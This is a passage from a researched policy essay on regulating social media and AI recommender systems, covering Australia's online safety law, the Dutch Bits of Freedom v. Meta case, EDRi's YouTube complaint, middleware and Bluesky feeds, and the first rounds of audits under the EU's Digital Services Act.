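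The feed choice is a small part of the Act, which mainly imposes a duty on online services, including games and AI chatbots, to keep users safe from serious harm as far as is reasonably practicable. Providers must assess their risks in writing every year and protect under-18s from harmful design features as well as harmful content. The government first proposed a maximum fine of A$109 million. The Greens, whose votes it needed in the Senate, got the maximum raised to 5% of global revenue for the largest companies, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). Their deal with the government also lets people claim damages from platforms that breach the duty, as Taylor (2026) reports in *Digital duty of care laws*.

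The opposition leader called the law authoritarian and promised to repeal it if he wins the 2028 election. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that the United States government had objected in September to "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems", which it regards as rigid design mandates. A rule that lets each user choose avoids much of that criticism, since anyone who likes the recommended feed can keep it.

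### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

A right to switch off a profiled feed does little for users if the option is hard to find or the profiled feed keeps coming back. Those were the main complaints in a Dutch lawsuit that Fabbri recounts in *Ineffective by design*. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta's Irish subsidiary in September 2025, using a fast procedure for urgent cases because the Netherlands was about to hold a parliamentary election. Facebook and Instagram already had a feed that didn't use profiling, but the apps went back to the profiled one at every new session, and even when a user moved from one section to another. Users who found the option got an interface that lacked important functions.

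The District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta on October 2, 2025. It reasoned that a user has to take a deliberate step to select the non-profiled feed, and that moving to another section of the app is not a decision to reverse that step. It therefore found that making people choose again each time they open the app was incompatible with the wording of Article 27 of the DSA. The court added that this caused "choice fatigue", contrary to Article 25, which prohibits interfaces that manipulate users or impair their ability to decide freely.

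The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice when they move between sections or close the app. Meta also had to make the option directly accessible on Facebook's home page, on the home page of Instagram's Android app, and in the Reels video sections of both services. The court cited Meta's own comment sections, where users can change the order with a tap, as a model of easy access.

Meta had asked that any order expire after the election. It also argued that it could not comply within two weeks because the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri concludes that Meta did not intend to comply, but these arguments don't prove that. The changes did take less time than Meta had estimated. It changed the interface for Dutch users on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling and six days after an extended deadline. Around 4% of users kept the old version until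 at least mid-March, which Meta attributed to bugs.

Meta appealed in January but withdrew most of its objections the day before the hearing, leaving only procedural points, chiefly whether the case had been urgent. On March 10 the appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the maximum penalty for non-compliance to €10 million. In May, Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews how the lower courts applied the law but does not reopen the facts. That appeal is pending. If Meta wins, it may be able to bring back the old interface. If Bits of Freedom wins, the ruling would not bind courts elsewhere, but they might well follow it.

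Meta maintains that the European Commission, the main enforcer of the DSA against the largest platforms, should settle such questions rather than national courts. When Fabbri wrote, the Commission had given no detailed guidance on how to design these options. As a result, a Facebook user in Breda has a choice that lasts, while a user across the border in Antwerp gets the older design under the same article.

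### The complaint against YouTube

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels network of campaign groups, sent its *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) to the Belgian regulator in March and asked it to involve the European Commission. The complaint is based on a test of YouTube's website and apps in February. EDRi found that users could get non-profiled recommendations only by switching off YouTube History, which lets people find videos they have watched. This took at least five steps on the web and seven in the Android app, while switching back took two clicks. None of the screens mentioned that a non-profiled option existed.

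Users who completed the steps got an almost blank home page with a permanent prompt to turn the history back on. YouTube still recommended videos beside the one they were watching, presumably without profiling. EDRi takes this as proof that Google could fill the home page too, for example with the most-watched videos of the past day.

The complaint about bundling looks strong, because a service can save a list of watched videos without using it to rank anything. The blank home page raises a harder legal question. Article 38 requires an option for "each" recommender system, and EDRi argues that the home page is a recommender system without one. Google could answer that a page with no recommendations involves no profiling. But that reading would let a provider comply by making refusal as unattractive as possible, which is difficult to reconcile with Article 25. EDRi also argues that users should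 be able to make the non-profiled feed their default. It concedes that the DSA does not say so explicitly, and derives the requirement from Articles 25 and 27, as the Amsterdam court did when it ordered Meta to preserve users' choices.

EDRi cites LinkedIn as a better model because a menu at the top of its feed lets people choose between "Most relevant first" and "Most recent first". EDRi also wants a user's choice to hold across devices until the user changes it.

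### Whether an off switch gives users much

Angus and colleagues welcome the Australian duty of care but think the off switch is the wrong focus, since even a date-ordered feed needs algorithms to catch spam and place advertisements. The September draft defines a recommender feature as one that selects material using any information linked to a user's account. A list of followed accounts is such information, so even a plain "Following" feed seems to count as a recommender.

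Sorting a feed by date also has biases. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts that each post once a day and one that posts 50 times. The busy account fills a third of the feed. An author who learns this has a reason to post more often, just as an author who learns that replies have a weight of 10 has a reason to start arguments.

Angus and colleagues mainly object that a choice between two modes designed by the platform gives people little say. A feed could favour the accounts a person loves most, let people nominate sources they value, or let them adjust the ranking objective itself. They add that recommendation can serve users well when its makers design it for a different goal. For example, YouTube worked with outside experts to limit how often teenagers see videos that are harmless individually but may do damage in large numbers, such as make-up tutorials. Australians under 16 lost that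 protection when the country's age limit for social media closed their accounts.

Supporters of the switch can accept most of this. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decisions, calls turning off personalised recommendations "a sensible start" and wants further reform. Date order also has the advantage that users can check it by looking at the feed, which they cannot do when posts are ranked by a weighted sum of predictions. They can see whether each post is older than the one above it and whether they follow its author, although they cannot see what the platform left out.

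Others defend the switch for its effects. Brooke Nickel, a public health researcher quoted in Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws* (2026), expects it to protect people from repeated exposure to misleading health claims. It would do so when the claims come from strangers, but not when they come from an influencer selling supplements whom the person already follows.

Others think the Australian plan does not go far enough because people have to act to refuse. Most of the experts whose views Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* would have preferred an opt-in system, in which people get algorithmic recommendations only if they ask for them. The Greens and the campaign group Teach Us Consent took the same position, according to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*. People Before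 Profit's *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains an Irish bill that would bar video platforms from using profiling to recommend content to adults who have not opted in.

The case for an opt-in rule depends on how many people keep the setting they start with, which is an empirical question, and on what the starting feed contains. A new user who follows nobody would open an empty page, so the rule must give beginners something to see, such as posts that are popular with everyone. Somebody must then choose how to measure popularity, which raises the question about weights again.

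### Rankings made by someone else

Letting users replace the ranking addresses the complaint about two fixed modes, because outsiders can offer many more. The best-known proposal is in Stanford University's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale* (Fukuyama, Richman, Goel and colleagues, 2020). It proposes middleware, which is software from an independent company that sits between a platform and its users and shapes what those users see. The mildest version only adds labels, for instance to disputed news stories. In the strongest version, the middleware decides the order of the platform's posts, creating a third-party feed, which is a ranking made by someone other than the platform.

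The Stanford group worried mainly about political power. A few companies can amplify or bury a point of view across a whole country, and even if their current owners behave well, the next ones may not. The group doubted that breaking up the companies would help, since network effects could let one of the pieces grow dominant again. They also did not want governments deciding which speech to promote. Middleware would spread this power among many firms, and each user would choose one.

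Outsiders can already change a platform's ranking to a limited extent without its permission. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) describes a browser extension that intercepted X's feed before it reached the screen. A language model scored posts for hostility to political opponents and for anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved high-scoring posts up or down. The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign and had 1,256 participants. Those who saw less of this material rated the opposing party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale. The extension did not need X's cooperation, but it could reorder only posts X had already sent, and it did not work in the phone app.

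### How a custom feed works on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network that resembles X, is designed to let users publish their own feeds and subscribe to other people's. The company calls this a "marketplace of feeds".

The person who makes a feed runs a small service on their own server or a rented one. The service reads the firehose, a public stream of every post, like and follow on the network, and keeps a list of the posts that fit its rule. When somebody opens the feed, the app contacts Bluesky's server, which requests posts from the feed service and identifies the user. The service returns an ordered list of post addresses, known as a skeleton, without text or pictures. Bluesky's server then fetches the posts, leaves out those from blocked accounts and anything its moderators have taken down, and sends the page to the app.

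This division of labour gives the feed's maker complete control over which posts appear and in what order. A maker who dislikes the angry post can set the weight on a reply at 2, ignore replies or pick posts by hand, without anyone's approval. The maker can also draw on any public post, whereas a browser extension can only use the posts that the platform chose. Because Bluesky stores the pictures and handles the accounts, a simple feed is cheap to run.

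The maker of a Bluesky feed has less information than a platform would. Likes and replies are public, but the firehose does not include how long someone looked at a post. Supporters may count that as a gain, since it makes it harder to build a feed around watch time. Subscribers still depend on the maker, who does not have to publish the feed's rules. A feed called "Calm News" could quietly favour its maker's clients. If subscribers notice, they can drop the feed and keep all their contacts.

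### The legal route to replacement

Bluesky opened its network voluntarily, but older platforms have mostly become more closed. In January 2023 Twitter cut off independent apps such as Tweetbot, which many people used to read the site. Later that year Reddit began charging for access to its data, and the developer of the Apollo app shut it down after estimating that the new prices would cost $20 million a year. If a replacement depends on the provider's permission, users can lose it whenever the provider changes its terms.

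Tools that work without a platform's permission carry legal risk. In 2021 Facebook banned Louis Barclay and threatened legal action over Unfollow Everything, his extension that emptied a user's news feed by automatically unfollowing every friend and page. The researcher Ethan Zuckerman wanted to build a successor and asked an American court in 2024 to declare it lawful. The judge dismissed the case because the tool did not yet exist, which left the question undecided.

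Advocates of middleware want interoperability laws, which would require services to let other companies' software connect to them. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires large messaging services such as WhatsApp to exchange messages with rivals that request it, and lets users of the biggest platforms send a continuous copy of their data to a service they authorize. Neither rule requires Facebook to accept another company's ranking inside its own app. In the United States, the ACCESS Act, which senators first introduced in 2019 and Congress has not passed, would have let people appoint an outside service to manage their accounts and settings. A 2025 Utah law requires social networks to let users move their data and connections to other services.

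A law could require social networks to exchange posts with each other, to accept outside rankings, or both. Exchanging posts lets people move to another network without losing contact with their friends, while accepting outside rankings lets them stay on the platform and change the order of what they read.

### Privacy, cost, moderation and fragmentation

In *The Future of Platform Power*, Keller (2021) supports middleware in principle but identifies several problems that its advocates left open, including privacy. If a woman asks an outside company to rank her Facebook feed, the company has to read posts that her brother shared only with friends, and he never agreed to that. Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal began in a similar way, when a quiz app collected data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never installed it.

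One way to protect private posts is to let outside companies rank only public ones. This suits Bluesky, where nearly everything is public, but would leave out much of what people value on Facebook. Alternatively, the ranking software could run on the user's phone, so that private posts from friends and family never reach the company that wrote the software. The platform could also run the outside company's software on its own servers, but the platform would then control what data the software receives and how well it performs.

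The cost depends heavily on what the outside service does. Suppose a language model costs $0.10 per million tokens (word fragments) it reads, a post takes 200 tokens, and the user opens the app ten times a day. Rescoring the 35 posts that reach the screen each time would cost about $2.50 a year. Scoring 3,000 candidates each time, so that the service can find posts the platform passed over, would cost about $220. A service with many subscribers can greatly reduce the second figure by scoring each post once and reusing the result, as Carroll and colleagues do with their stored lists of numbers. The Stanford group suggested that platforms help cover the remaining cost by sharing advertising revenue with middleware companies, but that would give those companies the same reason as the platforms to prolong visits.

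Moderation is harder to divide. If every user could choose who removes content, those who most want to see threats would choose a service that leaves threats up. The usual reply is that the platform should remove illegal material for everybody while others decide on the rest. Bluesky works roughly this way. Its own moderators enforce minimum standards, and independent groups label posts, which users can then choose to hide, blur or see as normal. This protects people from what they do not want to read. It does less for the target of a harassment campaign, who can hide the abuse from herself but cannot stop others from reading it and joining in.

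The last worry is that people will choose rankings that flatter their politics, until neighbours no longer see any of the same news. The Stanford group accepted that middleware would not cure polarization and might worsen it for some people, but considered concentrated power the greater danger. Supporters can add that platforms already show each person a different feed, using rules that person did not choose. Piccardi and colleagues found that an outside ranking can reduce hostility between parties, but that hostility rose by about as much among participants whose feeds showed more of the hostile material. A third-party feed could cause such a rise deliberately.

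### Agents that filter other systems

A personal AI agent could reduce the need for a special arrangement with each platform. The user tells the agent what they want to read, and it searches feeds, search engines and websites and passes on a small part of what it finds. It could read a hundred posts about housing policy and return the one that explains the policy, with a note on what people were arguing about. *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) argues that such agents could recommend content based on what people say they want, without the mass collection of behavioural data that current systems rely on.

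An agent would also help people using systems that have no feed to switch off or sort by date. For example, a traveller who distrusts one assistant's hotel recommendation can have a second assistant check the first one's claims against other sites. This works best if a different company runs the second assistant.

Platforms may block the agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf, and accused it of disguising the agent's visits as a person's. Perplexity replied that software acting on a user's instructions should have the same access as the user. If the courts side with Amazon, agents will need platforms' permission, as Tweetbot did. Even an agent with access can read only what the platform serves to that account. If the agent opens every post to judge it, the platform may record each one as something the user wanted to see.

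The larger difficulty is that the agent has a provider too. The agent's behaviour depends on training rewards, written rules and hidden instructions, and its provider may sell advertising. The agent also reads across all the user's services, so it can learn more about the user than any single platform could. Somebody who replaces X's feed with an agent gives up a ranking whose weights are public, and the agent has no equivalent weights to publish. The agent returns a short summary, so the user no longer sees the posts it left out.

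*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) warns that the companies that dominate today's platforms are likely to dominate AI agents too, and to use them to monitor users more closely and make it harder for them to leave. The paper calls instead for agents that users control, which it argues would require public access to computing power and capable models, interoperability rules, and safety standards.

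Users can reduce some of the risk by choosing an agent from a company that owns no platform and sells no advertisements, paying for it directly, and occasionally checking the original feed to see what the agent left out. Switching agents is easier than leaving a social network because users don't leave their friends behind, though what the agent has learned about their tastes may be hard to transfer. Running an openly released model at home keeps the user's reading history private, but the model retains any objectives it acquired in training, and the user usually can't find out what they are.

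## The view that independent auditors should examine the goals on users' behalf

Someone who replaces X's feed with an outside ranking or a personal agent still has little evidence for judging the replacement, because they see only the posts it selects. Supporters of auditing want people with better access and more skill to examine these systems on everyone's behalf.

### Why users would need someone to look for them

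The argument starts from doubts about two more familiar remedies, privacy and user control. Withholding personal data removes one means of manipulation, but it also makes recommendations much less useful. Few people would put up for long with the recommendations a video site gives them when they are logged out. Privacy also does not guarantee much protection, since a feed without profiles can still favour angry posts.

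User control has a different weakness, which is that most people leave settings alone. Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt of Netflix wrote in 2015 that customers ask for as much choice as possible, but that a few well-chosen suggestions work better. The people who do adjust settings are unusual, so a provider that learns from them must guess what everyone else would have wanted. Even their settings leave most decisions to the system. If a reader asks for more explainers about housing, the system still has to work out which posts qualify, and it has traditionally done so from other people's behaviour. A language model can instead judge a post by reading it, before anyone clicks on it, but the provider chooses the model.

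Competition normally protects people who can't inspect what they buy, because buyers warn each other about bad products. It works less well when quality is hard to judge or the harm comes late. A diner can tell that a meal is dull but not that it will make him ill next week. The problem may be worse with feeds, because what people read shapes what they know and want, including what they would think to complain about. People who suspect this should be willing to pay someone to investigate, which would create demand for auditors.

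But users who cannot judge a feed may also be unable to judge an audit of it, or to tell a careful auditor from a lenient one. One proposed answer is counter-auditors, who are paid for exposing mistakes in the auditors' work. Nobody has shown that such a market would produce accurate audits. Counter-auditors would need much the same access as auditors, and somebody would have to pay both. The idea also assumes that auditors work for users, but European law makes the platform their customer.

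### What each method can show

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts on the live service and record what it shows them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. Reading TikTok's documentation would not have revealed these false explanations.

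Solarova and colleagues also sketch a test of whether a platform uses profiling to target advertisements at minors, which the DSA prohibits. Half the accounts would claim to be 14 to 17 years old and half 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, genders and countries. Each account would watch videos on its assigned interest for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the researchers would compare how many ads matched the accounts' interests in each age group. Since the groups differ only in stated age, a reliable difference in their ads must come from how the platform treats age.

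The researchers would conclude that the platform profiles minors if minors' ads were not significantly less personalized than adults' ads. That inference is risky because a small test can miss a real difference. For example, if 40% of adults' ads and 20% of minors' ads matched their interests, the difference would not be significant at the usual 5% level with 25 ads from each group. The researchers would then wrongly accuse a platform that had switched off profiling for minors. With 250 ads from each group, the difference would be clearly significant.

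Solarova and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Scripted accounts behave more crudely than people and cover few of the ways people use a platform. Researchers have to build new software for each service and often cannot replicate earlier results.

Data donation uses records from real people instead of scripts. Europeans have a legal right to a copy of their personal data, so volunteers can download their viewing history and pass it to researchers. The history can cover months of ordinary use, but the company decides how to record it, and a list of watched videos omits everything the system evaluated but did not select.

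A browser extension records the page itself, including posts the volunteer scrolled past. Researchers can also use one to run experiments, as Piccardi and colleagues did when they reordered X's feed. But volunteers are rarely typical users, and extensions usually miss what people see in phone apps. Companies can also object. The German group AlgorithmWatch had about 1,500 volunteers monitoring Instagram until it ended the project in 2021, citing threats from Facebook.

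Data from the platform can cover every user, but researchers depend on the company to assemble it correctly. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given researchers left out about half of its American users. An Italian academic had noticed that the figures did not match another report Facebook had published.

Auditors can learn the most by inspecting a system from inside the company, where they can directly see a ranking weight such as the one Facebook once gave to emoji reactions. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) reports that each reaction, including the angry face, counted five times as much as a like. The public learned this from leaked documents, not from an audit.

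An examiner who can see the predictions can narrow down the weights without seeing them. In a feed that scores only likes and replies, if the angry post ranks above the explainer, a reply must count for more than 2.5 likes. Suppose that in another pair, the calmer post has a 0.30 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, while the angrier one has chances of 0.06 and 0.03. The two would tie if a reply counted for 12 likes, which is the gap in their chances of a like divided by the gap in their chances of a reply (0.24 ÷ 0.02). If the calmer post ranks higher, the weight lies between 2.5 and 12, and further pairs would narrow the range. An outsider with a thousand sock-puppet accounts sees the same rankings but not the probabilities, so cannot do this calculation.

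Inside access to a system does not always let researchers explain its behavior. Twitter kept a randomly chosen group of users on a chronological feed for years, which let Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, several of them Twitter staff, measure the effect of its algorithm. They reported in 2021 that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries, but they could not explain why.

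### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA combines self-assessment, paid audits and access for researchers. These duties apply only to the largest platforms and search engines.

Under Article 34, the company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, and also before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. It must consider how its recommender system contributes to these risks, which include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and users' well-being. Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which can include changing the ranking. The company would therefore have to assess what harm a reply weight of 10 might do and respond to what it finds, though neither article prohibits that weight.

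Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires an independent audit every year at the company's expense. The company chooses the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, as Anna Morandini explains in the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*. The auditor may not sell the company other services in the year before or after the audit, or audit it for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gets access to the company's data, staff, premises and algorithmic systems, and only the European Commission has comparable access.

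The auditor gives each obligation a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Auditors set their own criteria and methods. They may test algorithms in any audit, and must do so if they have reasonable doubts about compliance. A company that receives criticism has a month to say how it will respond, and must justify rejecting any recommendation. It has three months to publish the audit and may remove confidential material from it.

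An audit carries no penalty itself. The Commission can open an investigation, accept binding commitments from the company or fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*.

Article 40 lets researchers study the platforms' publicly accessible data, and vetted researchers can also request internal data to investigate systemic risks. A vetted researcher must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and show why the data are necessary. The application goes to a national regulator, which sends approved requests to the company. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, for example to protect trade secrets. The detailed rules, in a delegated act, took effect only on October 29, 2025.

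This route could supply the counter-auditors that the DSA otherwise lacks. A university group with internal data could check the conclusions of a platform's paid auditor. Civil society groups also want more resources for adversarial audits outside Article 37, according to the DSA Observatory.

### What the first auditors did

The first audit reports, on 19 services, came out in late 2024. Three accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, wrote 17 of them. They used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure once. These methods suit a payment-approval process, which should stay the same from month to month, much better than a ranking system that the company constantly retrains.

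The auditors also let the companies decide much of what the law meant. Article 27 requires options to be "directly and easily" accessible, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares how companies defined this requirement. Snap took "easily accessible" to mean available to all users, and Pinterest described a pop-up that opened the option with one click. TikTok removed its definition from the published report. Holznagel notes in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY's contract with Meta went further and ruled out legal interpretation by the auditor. He objects that an auditor who accepts the company's reading of the law assesses compliance with that reading, not with the law.

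The next table uses accounts by the Knight-Georgetown Institute and by Solarova and colleagues to show how auditors checked whether users could change the ranking.

| Service | Auditor | Check |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Confirmed that an option existed and was easy to reach |
| Pinterest | EY | Read documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the ranking |
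| Snapchat | EY | Read the code behind the setting, along with documentation and reports |
| TikTok | KPMG | Found that the options altered the ranking, but could not establish this for the whole period |
| X | FTI Consulting | Reviewed public information and internal documents |

EY varied its checks for the same requirement, so differences between audit firms do not explain all the variation. Its YouTube check was the most informative because EY looked at results. However, the published report does not state how much the recommendations changed, and a setting that replaced only one video in fifty would still have "influenced" the output.

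Solarova and colleagues noticed that companies seemed to fare worse when their auditors admitted gaps in the evidence. KPMG acknowledged such a gap in its audit of TikTok and reached a negative conclusion. EY reached a positive conclusion about YouTube, writing that it classified minors and adults with "reasonable accuracy" but giving no accuracy figure. The researchers read only the public versions of the audits, so EY may have had evidence that it did not publish.

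Facebook offers a better test of the method, because a court later examined the same feature. EY confirmed that users could easily reach the non-profiled feed and did not object to the app switching them back to the profiled one. In October 2025 the Amsterdam court ruled against Meta on both points in the Bits of Freedom case. Campaigners had found the fault by using the app. An auditor could have done the same in an afternoon, but would also have needed to decide that the law requires the app to keep a user's choice of feed.

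Checking documents once a year can also miss simpler problems. Fabbri (2026) records in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* that Facebook's page on the main parameters behind its notifications appeared blank before an update in March 2025, though the page may have been complete when EY inspected it.

Several auditors gave no answer on the most important questions. EY declined to reach a conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including those on risk assessment and manipulative design, because the Commission was investigating them and might hold contrary evidence. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the DSA and points out that an audit would be most useful for obligations under investigation. In its report on YouTube, EY also declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements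 in their reports. Users would have learned almost nothing from these reports about the goals of a feed.

### What changed in later rounds

By contrast, FTI Consulting, which audited X, assessed the company's handling of systemic risks despite an open investigation and reached negative conclusions. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, FTI found that X had not properly analysed how its recommender system affected those risks. X also claimed to have assessed the risks from its use of data but could not produce the document. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, saying the Commission might interpret the law differently, and hired BDO for the next audit.

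Changing auditors is legal and can protect independence, but the company chose BDO, whose industry group had already announced how its members would treat the disputed questions. The group's guidance advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission is investigating, and BDO withheld its conclusions.

The overall figures for the second round look better. According to the *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) by KPMG, itself one of the main DSA auditors, positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. There were no longer any negative conclusions on recommender systems, although many companies still gave too little detail about how they weight different signals.

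These percentages exclude cases in which auditors reached no conclusion, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. If 11 of 100 conclusions were negative one year, and auditors reached no conclusion in five of those 11 cases the next, the negative share would drop to 6 out of 95, or about 6%, even though no platform had changed anything. Readers cannot tell from the published totals how much of the actual fall happened this way. For the duty to assess systemic risks, auditors reached no conclusion in 18% of cases.

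A good audit result is also weak evidence about a service's goals. Wikipedia, a non-profit encyclopedia, had the highest share of negative conclusions in the second round, while the pornographic site Stripchat had a perfect record. The audits cover dozens of duties, such as replying to complaints on time, and a company can meet them all even if its feed promotes arguments. However, one auditor objected to a service's infinite scroll and time-limited offers as manipulative, so auditors can judge design even when they use accounting methods.

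The third round began to appear in late November 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that most companies now compared their protection of children with guidelines the Commission had issued in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe alternatives. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant for a second year. Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports do not establish whether companies keep users safe. The two have also helped build a searchable library of the documents so that outsiders can compare them across companies and years.

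The Commission did some of the work that auditors had left undone. In 2024, KPMG withheld its conclusions on TikTok's main duties under Articles 34 and 35. On November 6, 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", in which the feed recommends one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image. The finding rests on the same two articles, as Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. Such investigations can take years, so they cannot replace annual audits.

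### Audit-washing and its remedies

Critics call an audit that makes a company look accountable without changing anything "audit-washing". Meßmer and Degeling warned of it before the first DSA audits began. The record so far supports the charge against much of the first round, especially where auditors adopted the company's definitions and then approved its conduct, but it fits FTI's work less well. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law also reviewed the underlying risk assessments and concluded that, in their current form, they are unlikely to bring meaningful accountability, as reported in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026).

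Fixed standards would stop companies from defining their own duties. A standard might require that a user's choice of feed last until they change it, or that a control for seeing less of a topic reduce it by a stated amount for a stated time. The Commission can promote voluntary standards under the DSA, and its guidelines on minors suggest that companies and auditors will use a common standard when they have one. But a detailed standard can go out of date or encourage companies to design their systems just to pass the audit, which is partly why the Commission left the first auditors so much freedom.

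Scenario-based tests start from a particular harm. Meßmer and Degeling propose four steps: auditors study the platform and decide whom to consult, define scenarios, choose measurements, and evaluate the results in a report that others can reproduce. In February 2023, more than three years before the Commission's finding on TikTok, they gave the example of a young adult in a personal crisis whose feed shows too much content about self-harm. An auditor could have tested this scenario with sock puppets, donated data or TikTok's own records.

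How an auditor draws a sample affects what the audit finds. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, propose spot checks of content, with samples suited to each risk. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a feed in which half the videos concern self-harm. If everyone watches the same amount, such videos make up one in 2,000 videos shown. A random sample of 10,000 videos would contain about five, which would look like a minor problem spread across the whole platform. An auditor who sampled users and looked at each one's whole feed could find the users who were getting nearly all of these videos.

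The remedy with the best evidence behind it is to change who chooses and pays the auditor. In other industries, audits have gone wrong when the audited company did both. In 2008 an auditor working for the Peanut Corporation of America rated one of its plants "superior", months before a salmonella outbreak linked to the plant sickened more than 700 people. Financial audits still fail, although they have had legal safeguards for much longer than platform audits. Albert notes that a British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence, in a matter unrelated to X.

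Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different arrangement. For a randomly selected group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year it also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

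The engineers who repeated the measurements acted as counter-auditors, so the experiment supports counter-auditing as well as independent payment. It does not show how much each part of the package contributed. The experiment also had a numerical limit and an instrument to check compliance with it, whereas two honest auditors can disagree about whether a feed's effect on civic discourse is acceptable, whoever pays them. Independent payment would therefore help most with questions that have a clear test, such as whether an option persists or whether minors receive profiled ads.

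Europe could adopt much of this without a new tax, because the largest services already pay the Commission an annual supervisory fee. A similar charge could pay for auditors assigned by a public body. Solarova and colleagues list state-funded auditors, auditor rotation and adversarial audits among the alternatives that policymakers have overlooked. Rotation alone would not have prevented X's choice of BDO. However, a government that picks the auditors of a news feed might favour those who share its view of what people should read. Random assignment from a list of qualified firms, as in Gujarat, would limit that power.

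### Audits of AI assistants

No AI assistant has yet been through a public yearly audit of this kind. The nearest equivalent in European law is a voluntary code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which, with some exceptions, asks developers of the most capable models to have outside evaluators test the models for severe risks, including harmful manipulation. The developer sends the detailed results to the EU's AI Office, and users see at most a summary. Researchers have also begun to audit the goals that models learn in training, which generally requires more access than users have.

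ChatGPT will be the first major assistant to come under the DSA's system. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine in August 2026, and it has until the end of December to comply with the additional duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. If the timetable for the first platforms applies, OpenAI's auditor must finish by the end of 2027, and the report may not be public until early 2028. Article 27, which requires an explanation of the main ranking criteria, covers online platforms but not search engines, so the audit's usefulness will depend largely on how thoroughly the auditor examines OpenAI's assessment of systemic risks.

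An auditor of ChatGPT would find no weight on replies to inspect, but could test some of OpenAI's promises, such as its statement that advertisements do not influence answers. Outside researchers could ask ChatGPT to recommend a hotel thousands of times, with and without hotel ads in the conversation, and compare the recommendations. A consistent shift toward advertisers would contradict the promise. If no shift appeared, the influence might still be too small to detect, or it might have entered earlier through training and affected both sets of answers equally. An auditor inside the company could check whether the model receives information about advertisers when it writes an answer, and whether advertising revenue affected the choice of rewards used to train it.

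## The view that the law should limit which goals a system may pursue

An auditor who found that advertising revenue had shaped ChatGPT's training could publish the fact, but OpenAI would not have to change anything unless a rule prohibited the practice. Supporters of legal limits want such rules. They point out that settings, replacement feeds and audit reports all leave work to users, and that people who are young, tired or unhappy may be the least able to do it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, warns that off switches for addictive features could end up like cookie banners, a legal protection that companies made hard to use. On this view, the law should prohibit some objectives even if many users would agree to them, just as a restaurant may not serve spoiled meat even to diners who sign a waiver.

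### Duties of loyalty

A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must by law act in the interest of someone who depends on them and cannot easily check their work. A lawyer may charge a high fee but may not use a client's secrets to bid against the client. The American constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin wants to extend this idea to companies that hold people's data, calling them "information fiduciaries" in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014). Balkin and Zittrain argue that people can hardly do without these companies, which could use the information they collect against their users and can watch users far more closely than users can watch them. Since many people "shrug their shoulders" and trust the companies anyway, Balkin and Zittrain conclude that the law should require the companies to be trustworthy.

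Balkin's duty is less demanding for a social network than for a doctor. The network does not have to look after its users' health and may earn money from advertising, but it must not win people's trust and then use what it has learned to manipulate them.

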